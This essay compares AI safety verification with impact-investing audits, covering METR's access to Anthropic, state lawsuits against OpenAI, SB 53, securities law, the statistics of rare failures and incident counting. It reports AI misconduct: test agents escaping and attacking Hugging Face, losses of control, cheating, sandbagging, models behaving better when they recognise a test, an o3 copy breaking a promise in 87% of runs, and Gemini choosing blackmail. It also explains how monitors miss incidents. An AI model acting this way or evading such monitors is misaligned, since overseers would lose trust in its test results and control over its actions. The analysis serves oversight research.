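Some assessors see much more than public documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic linked the decision to the White House accord and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees got company equipment and a workspace. According to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder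 dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), METR may publish its conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information.

The terms of METR's work with developers have varied considerably within a single year, so "METR reviewed it" can mean several things. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the earliest project in the table below. It examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without their developers' knowledge, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, although it came out five days after Anthropic's announcement. The last row describes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

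| METR's work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information about how it used and monitored them | Companies could redact private information or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, but had no right to approve the final report |
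| Review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, 5 November 2026 | Internal benchmark and training data, interviews and the private Risk Report | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had, and whether the findings depended on it |

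The option to leave the pilot quietly should worry readers most. All four companies stayed, but if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing bad results, the public report would have looked the same. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for publishing this, and few verifiers in impact investing say anything comparable about their clients.

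### What the November assessment added

METR spent 11 weeks on the November assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Its most precise estimate used Anthropic's version of an index that tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

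METR also estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so even an outsider with full access would not have found a settled answer.

Press coverage left out some of these caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, although METR had warned that the index might not reflect progress on broader, less defined work.

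A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The private version of the August report explains much of the disagreement. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

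The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling, and someone who reads only "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. Anthropic had an honest reason to lean towards the lower side, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold comes near to selective reporting. No rater working from public documents could have found this omission, and a process check would have confirmed only that Anthropic had a procedure for making the estimate.

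METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious concern for a report about faster AI research, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and the public cannot tell which motive applies. METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement, instead of Anthropic's, on how fast Anthropic is moving.

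### Whether METR is independent enough

METR relies on donations, and received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant and needs for both its research and its tests. BlueMark, the best-known verifier in impact investing, takes payment from its clients, so METR is in a stronger position on funding.

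In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

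Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have challenged the August wording, so the November review is evidence against the charge that friendship has made METR useless. The complaint about size is harder to dismiss. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year's work for one person, and it covered only one of many questions about the company. METR's connections may also affect which criticisms it considers worth making, as METR partly concedes in its account of the pilot.

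The complaint about authority is correct. METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and during the November assessment Anthropic could decline its requests for information. Evaluators of unreleased or closed models can do little without the developer's cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

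Other work from the same period suggests that cooperation need not produce flattering results. According to METR's *Updates*, a review it published in October with a Redwood Research employee found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI systems. Developers also have fair reasons for some restrictions. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

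Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let another evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier evaluations, so readers cannot assume that an evaluator named in one model report also tested the next model.

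## Legal liability: what a court or regulator can test without a measure

METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it. A court or a regulator with the right powers can order a company to hand over its emails and test records, and can punish it for false statements. Neither needs an agreed measure of safety or social good to do this, because both can compare what the company said with what it knew, did or wrote down at the time.

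Suppose the stove fund tells investors, "We survey every household every year." A judge can check this against the surveys without knowing how to value a tonne of firewood. If the fund surveyed 2,000 of its 20,000 households, the statement is false. In the C-Quest case, regulators likewise compared the survey data with the figures the company submitted. Model reports contain similar statements. If a developer writes that outside testers had the final model for two weeks, a court can check the access logs without defining "safe".

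But a truthful statement can describe a useless programme. If a fund says it surveyed only 2,000 households, that statement can be true even if nobody cooks on the stoves.

### Facts and vague praise

American courts often excuse vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because they think no reasonable person relies on it. "We care deeply about rural families" is puffery because no document could prove it false, while "We survey every household" is a statement of fact.

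The asset manager DWS made both kinds of statement. Its American arm told clients that it followed a specific policy for considering environmental and social factors in its research. The SEC found that it had not carried out parts of that policy, and in 2023 the firm agreed to pay $19 million. The SEC did not have to decide whether DWS's investments did any good. DWS had also called itself a leader in the field and said that ESG was part of its DNA. An American judge might have dismissed those phrases as puffery, but German prosecutors cited them when they fined DWS €25 million in 2025.

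Eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also object to both kinds. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as a tool that "puts safety first". A court would struggle to test that phrase alone, because nobody can say how often a company must choose safety over profit for safety to come "first". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also say OpenAI did not keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A court could check that much more easily, because a company that runs large data centres keeps records of who uses them.

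### What European rules changed

A fund's name is usually closer to praise than to fact, but ESMA's guidelines on fund names, which applied to existing funds from May 2025, made names easier to check. A fund with an ESG word in its name must invest at least 80% of its money in line with what the name suggests. If the word is an environmental term, the fund must also avoid certain companies, such as those earning 10% or more of their revenue from oil. ESMA did not have to define sustainability to set these rules, and anyone with a list of the fund's holdings can check it for oil companies.

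ESMA studied the effects of the guidelines in December 2025, using nearly 1,000 notices to shareholders from the EU's 25 largest fund managers. Regulation Tomorrow reports that two thirds of the funds that reacted changed their names. More than half changed their investment policies, mainly by excluding fossil fuels. More than a sixth must therefore have done both.

Most of the renamed funds dropped all ESG words, but half of those replaced them with other wording. An investor should check the new wording as carefully as the old.

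ESMA also examined the portfolios of 4,000 funds with ESG words in their names. Funds that held more in fossil fuels were more likely to drop the words, and those that kept the words cut their fossil fuel holdings more than other funds. Both changes made fund names more accurate. The cuts may overstate the effect of the guidelines, because managers who already planned to sell oil shares had the least reason to change the name. Selling shares to another investor also does not by itself reduce emissions.

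The EU's disclosure regulation, which created the Article 8 and Article 9 categories, is harder to assess because managers chose their own category. Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2024), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, built an index to test the regulation's effect. For each quarter, they took the trades that lowered a fund's carbon intensity (its companies' emissions relative to their size) and subtracted those that raised it. They then estimated how much of the new money flowing into the fund had no matching effort to cut carbon, and scaled that amount from 0 to 100. A high score means that the fund attracted new money while its manager did little to cut carbon.

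The researchers compared changes in this index for Article 8 and Article 9 funds with changes for funds that made no sustainability claim, much as the Rikers evaluators used 19-year-olds as a comparison group. Article 9 funds improved relative to the comparison funds, but Article 8 funds did not improve significantly. The researchers found no such effect in the years before the regulation, so a long-running trend is a less likely explanation.

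This is fairly good evidence that Article 9 managers shifted towards companies with lower emissions. But the index has two weaknesses as a measure of greenwashing. It can fall because investors sent less money, even if the manager made no extra effort. It also doesn't take into account what the fund claimed, so an Article 9 fund that finances clinics, and says so, could score badly for not cutting carbon. Abouarab and colleagues cite work by Scheitza and Busch, who found that only about a third of impact funds met the criteria for real impact investing.

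### When companies stop making claims

Investors lose nothing of value when the threat of liability makes a fund full of oil shares drop the word "green", but the same threat can silence a manager whose claim is probably true. Suppose a fund's name brings in €400,000 a year in extra fees, the manager is 95% sure that the name meets the rules, and a mistake would cost €10 million in fines and legal bills. The 5% risk costs €500,000 on average, which is more than the extra fees, so a prudent manager drops the name even though 19 out of 20 such names would have been accurate.

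Another response is to make vaguer claims. Because courts often excuse puffery, a cautious lawyer may replace "we survey every household every year" with "we are committed to listening to households", which is safer for the fund but tells investors almost nothing. AI developers have the same incentive to promise "rigorous testing" rather than publish the score at which they would withhold a model, because a future plaintiff could use the published score against them.

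Lawmakers can limit these effects by requiring companies to publish specific information, so that staying silent is also an offence, and by excusing reasonable mistakes, both of which California has tried.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report on their new models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the act also prohibits "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or whether a company is following its own framework. The word "materially" limits the ban to errors that matter, so a wrong date in a footnote would rarely count.

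*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may break this law by wrongly saying that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, but probably not by wrongly saying that its chatbot is suitable for a lonely 14-year-old. A parent challenging the second claim would have to use ordinary consumer law.

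The penalty clause, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It covers false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can enforce it. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. They also exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

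The exemption protects the honest errors described earlier and makes it less risky for developers to speak. The lower penalty is harder to defend. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest of them. A company could break the law many times before the fines cost more than delaying a model, so much of the deterrent comes from bad publicity.

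The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without those safeguards.

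OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

A court could resolve this without a measure of safety, by reading the framework as it stood before the release and finding out which safeguards the model had. But if the text supports either reading, OpenAI benefits from its own loose drafting. It could have clarified the sentence before it had a model that the sentence might affect. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued in Fortune that SB 53 requires very little, since a developer chooses its own plan and may change it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

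### The suits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts under its own consumer protection law: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed a similar case in June, and its Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. California followed on 16 November with a case about how OpenAI tests its models. These cases are at an early stage, and the claims described below are allegations.

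| Statement, as the plaintiffs describe it | Who objects | What a court could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "safe by default" | The eight states | Which protections were on when a new user opened the app |
| The app suits users of 13 and over | The eight states | What OpenAI knew about its effects on teenagers, and how it checked ages |
| ChatGPT can do complicated tasks without human oversight | The eight states | Its error rates on those tasks |
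| OpenAI monitors its experimental models closely and tests them in secure environments | California | Monitoring records from summer 2026 |

"Safe by default" could mean only that the protections are on unless the user turns them off, which is a fact about settings. If it means that an ordinary user will come to no harm, it is a much bigger claim that OpenAI would find hard to support.

The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide. To prove that it caused a death, they would have to show what the person would probably have done without it, which is the baseline problem again. Deception is easier to prove. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers while its own records showed serious problems, the statement could be misleading even if nobody can establish how many teenagers it harmed.

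The eight lawsuits are weaker evidence than eight separate inquiries would be. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The eight courts may still reach different results, because their laws differ.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and said the company would work with the states on rules for the whole industry. His response is relevant to what OpenAI should do next, but it does not answer the charge of deception, because the states object to statements going back to November 2022 and controls added later cannot make those statements true.

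The states want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until independent monitors have confirmed that its safeguards are adequate. A judge would have to decide what "adequate" means to grant that request, so the lack of a measure matters again when the court chooses a remedy.

California's case is the clearest example of comparing what a company said with records of what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges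 that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are the Attorney General's summary and may not be OpenAI's words. If OpenAI did use them, it has a serious problem, because constant oversight should have revealed a two-day attack. If it wrote only that it had "robust monitoring", it could argue that even a robust system misses things. Readers need the original sentences and their dates to judge the claim.

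According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. A court could still use the count, because a company that has seen the first 20 failures has little basis for continuing to assure the public that its tests are secure.

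California says OpenAI has obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. So even an investigator with legal powers may wait a long time for the records needed for the comparison. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Like the reply to the eight states, this response concerns what happened afterwards.

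The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance. The nuisance claim concerns whether the testing endangered the public. It does not depend on anything OpenAI said, and a judge cannot settle it by comparing two documents. The same is true of much of a suit that four non-profits brought on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with cyberattacks by AI agents, and they ask for a court order instead of damages.

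### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing one unnamed source, reports that the FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. To show deception, investigators would need to compare what the companies said in their marketing with what the incident records show they knew. The source also said the FTC plans to make top executives testify.

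The FTC can demand documents to look for false statements without accusing a company of making any. Its investigation is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI made one.

### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can now sue if it misleads them about safety. US laws differ on what a claimant must prove about the speaker's state of mind.

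| Law | State of mind required | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | None, if the statement is likely to deceive | The state, and people who lost money or property |
| SB 53 | Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | California's Attorney General |
| Securities Act of 1933, for documents used to sell new shares | None, when the defendant is the company itself | Buyers of those shares |
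| Securities Exchange Act of 1934, for a company's public statements generally | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Investors who traded on them, and the SEC |

The Securities Act of 1933 is the strictest law for Anthropic. If its offering documents contain a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, buyers can recover losses even if everyone at the company believed the statement. A false statement in a blog post carries less legal risk, because investors would have to show that the company was at least reckless.

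An opinion such as "We believe the risk is very low" is not false merely because the risk turns out to be high. But in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document can still mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" when its private estimate was just below two. If a company used such a sentence to sell shares, a court might examine this kind of omission.

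Promises are harder to challenge, because a promise that a company meant to keep does not become a false statement when the company later changes its mind. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would not be enough to challenge the pledge without evidence that it was insincere. Congress also protects many forecasts and plans that listed companies publish with suitable warnings. That protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, but a similar rule developed by judges protects forecasts with specific warnings.

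In a 2021 case against Google's owner, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company may deceive investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A reader can therefore check whether an AI developer's risk disclosures present past events as mere possibilities. For example, "Our agents could gain access to outside systems" could mislead investors if the company's agents have already done so.

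Securities law compensates investors, though, not the public. Suppose a developer states in its offering documents that its bioweapon filters cover all its traffic. An investor pays $100 a share, and the price falls to $80 when the truth emerges. She may recover up to $20 a share. If the price does not fall, she recovers nothing, even if the missing filters put thousands of people in danger. Disclosing a problem before investors buy also protects a company. Anthropic revealed in August that its filters had been off for some contractor chats, so people who bought shares in November would struggle to argue that it had hidden this.

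Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main company. The directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires the company to report to its shareholders on that purpose at least every two years, but does not set a unit for public benefit or specify how much profit the directors should give up for it. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so someone harmed by a model who owns no shares cannot bring that claim. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

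## Where safety outcomes differ from social outcomes

Courts, auditors and raters can use much the same methods to check what a stove fund or an AI developer said or did. Outcomes are harder to compare because a stove fund tries to make an ordinary benefit more common, while an AI developer also has to prevent harms that are rare or have never happened. The developer relies on tests for this, and the model being tested may detect them.

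### What a clean record can rule out

A surveyor can estimate how many of a programme's 20,000 stoves are still in use by visiting 300 homes. If 210 of those households still cook on the stove, the share in use across the programme is very probably between 65% and 75%, which is precise enough to decide whether to pay for more stoves. Testing an AI model 300 times provides much less information about the risk of a rare disaster, because the tests will most likely produce no disaster whether the model is fairly safe or extremely safe.

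A short calculation shows how much a clean record rules out. If p is the chance that the model fails on any one trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 sets of n trials would have no failures.

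| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone do not show that. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A developer that runs 1,000 one-minute conversations at a time can finish that many in about two days. Three million eight-hour tasks for an AI agent, also run 1,000 at a time, would take nearly three years, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished.

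The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If 300 test requests are really 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, there are only 30 trials, and a failure rate of about 10% is still plausible. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that prompts written for a test can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable, and suggest real conversations as a complement. Real conversations help with everyday faults but less with misuse, because few ordinary users ask for a weapon. Attackers also don't behave like random users, since one who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards will use it again and may share it.

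Social programmes can cause rare harms too. If one stove in 5,000 has a bad weld that could start a fire, a survey of 300 homes has a 94% chance of missing every faulty stove, although there are about four among the 20,000. Safety and social outcomes therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large. Most of the good or harm that a stove programme does happens in ordinary kitchens, where a small survey will find it. Much of the harm people fear from advanced AI would come from events that a test of that size would miss.

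Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing each step of a disaster separately. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, and 300 trials of each without a failure suggest that each fails at most 1% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all three will fail together at most about once in a million attempts, so 900 trials replace the three million needed to test that rate directly. But if a single trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats all three once in every 1,000 attempts, the true rate is a thousand times higher than the calculated one, and the 900 trials could easily have missed the trick. Such an argument therefore needs evidence that the safeguards do not share a weakness.

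### Counting incidents

Many harms are common enough to count, and so are near misses, in which something goes wrong but the worst outcome is avoided. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. OpenAI published six reports with it, covering behaviour from the previous six months.

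Incidents are closer to outcomes than test scores are. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to find the answers to a test may get a perfect score, and only the incident report will show the break-in. Incidents can also reveal problems that testers didn't anticipate.

As with the losses of control in California's complaint, however, a reader can't calculate a failure rate from six reports without knowing the number of tasks. The reader also needs to know what share of the incidents the company noticed. Suppose company A has 100 incidents in a million tasks and detects 80 of them, while company B has 300 in a million tasks and detects 30. If both publish every incident they detect, B will look much safer even though it had three times as many incidents.

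One remedy is to plant fake incidents and count how many the monitors find. If A's monitors catch 40 of 50 planted incidents, they catch about 80%, and its 80 real reports suggest a true total of 100. If B's monitors catch only five of 50, its 30 real reports suggest a total of 300. Without this correction, a reader who compares the two published counts will favor B, whose count is lower because its monitors miss more incidents. The correction works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

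Near misses are useful evidence about a catastrophe only when the two have similar causes. For example, incidents in which agents enter other companies' systems during tests are a warning that agents might one day do so on a larger scale, but they are almost no evidence about whether a model would help someone make a virus.

### Tests that the model recognises

People change their answers to suit whoever is asking. If an employee of the stove company visits a family to ask whether they use their new stove, a polite cook may say yes even if they don't. The employee at least knows that any error probably favors the company, and can check the answer by attaching a temperature sensor to the stove.

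AI models may also respond differently when they recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this could make a model look safer than it is. It could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

Some evidence shows models behaving better when they recognise a test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two of Anthropic's models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one situation, and peralice calls the results very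 tentative. If they hold up, a tester who made the test obvious would have recorded about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without the hint.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how the agents handled comparable decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a warning is there to test its persistence might proceed despite it in order to pass.

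Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect, but naming the evaluation's correct purpose improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose.

Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how AI models respond to judgement, reports a similar finding about Gemini from Google DeepMind's researchers. The model did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. It acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, and in one case it treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution in its written reasoning.

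An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, comes closest to the polite cook. 钛媒体's Chinese news article *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes how the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, and was given a programming task it could complete only by editing that file.

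One copy of a late training version of o3 had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and it broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model's behaviour followed what it had learned about the grader, even though the leaders wanted the opposite. In a similar way, a survey respondent may answer to please the interviewer rather than the company's head office.

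AI developers have equivalents of the temperature sensor. They can monitor real use, imitate it closely, or use tools that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity (whether a test result carries over to real use) and acknowledges that each method has limits.

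The harder problem is that AI developers train the models they test. Surveying families about their stoves does little to teach them how to answer the next survey. But *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online review, reports that Anthropic trained and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on very similar artificial scenarios. During that training, the model went from saying it was being tested in 20% of those scenarios to saying so in 80%. A developer can therefore improve a model's scores while making them less informative.

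The problem extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and that researchers can still study it directly in current models, which is a reason to do so now.

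Readers of a model report need to know how much evaluation awareness changed the result, as well as how often it occurred. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had a judge rate each audit conversation from 1 to 10. The judge rated 43% of the conversations 6 or higher, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, but cheema complains that it gave almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

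Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of its audit conversations, all of them among the 57% in which awareness of the test did not shape its choices. If it would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43% without that awareness, its true rate is 3.5%. If it would have misbehaved in every one of them, its true rate is 45%. Anthropic could narrow that range by rerunning the same conversations while suppressing the internal signs of awareness, or by comparing them with similar conversations from real use.

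Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the right kind of evidence. But their finding that OpenAI's models are safer in use than in tests gives the company a reason to discount bad test results, and outsiders cannot check it because they cannot see the real conversations. Even if the finding is correct for ordinary warnings and restrictions, it doesn't show how the models would behave in rare situations that nobody has observed in use.

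### When silence is proper

A stove fund can publish its survey questions without endangering anyone, though it may need to remove families' names, and a manager may call the method proprietary. Publishing some details of AI safety testing could be dangerous. Questions about how to grow a dangerous virus could teach an attacker something, and a description of what a company's monitors miss could help a person or an AI agent avoid detection.

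A developer can be right to withhold information that could cause harm, but it can also withhold information to hide an embarrassing result. Outsiders can rarely tell which, so it is more useful to ask whether the developer could have published something harmless that answered the same question.

| What the developer withholds | Danger in publishing it | What it could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
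| Questions about dangerous biology | They may teach an attacker | The number of questions, who wrote them, the score and the threshold |
| A prompt that defeats the safeguards | It works until the developer fixes the fault | How long testers took to find it, and the prompt itself once it no longer works |
| Gaps in the monitoring | Someone could exploit them | The share of planted incidents the monitors caught |
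| The score that would have stopped the release | None that is obvious | The score |
| Methods that speed up AI research | They could help other developers go faster | An outside assessor's conclusion, with a list of the evidence withheld |

A developer that withholds biology questions but publishes everything in the right-hand column is acting consistently with a security motive. Consistency over time is another useful sign. If a company published a score when its model did badly at a dangerous task, but calls the same kind of score too sensitive after the next model does well, something besides the danger of publishing has probably changed too.

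Some questions cannot be answered publicly without causing harm, so the public needs someone else to examine the evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, describes one such arrangement. Staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The announcement states what they plan to assess, what they expect to publish and what conditions they will work under, so readers can check whether the eventual report omits a planned subject.

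Access can still fall short of what a company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November and considers all four good choices. But he points out that Sam Altman pledged in September to give such assessors the same access as employees, and the agreements do not provide it. OpenAI may have sound security reasons for the narrower access. If so, it could state them, since explaining why an assessor can't enter a system need not reveal what is in it.

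### Warnings that advertise power

AI developers can gain from sounding dangerous as well as from sounding safe. They often say alarming things about their own products, and a warning that a model could break into a bank also suggests that it would be very good at finding weaknesses for the bank's security team. Impact fund managers, by contrast, do not tell investors that the stoves they fund could start large fires.

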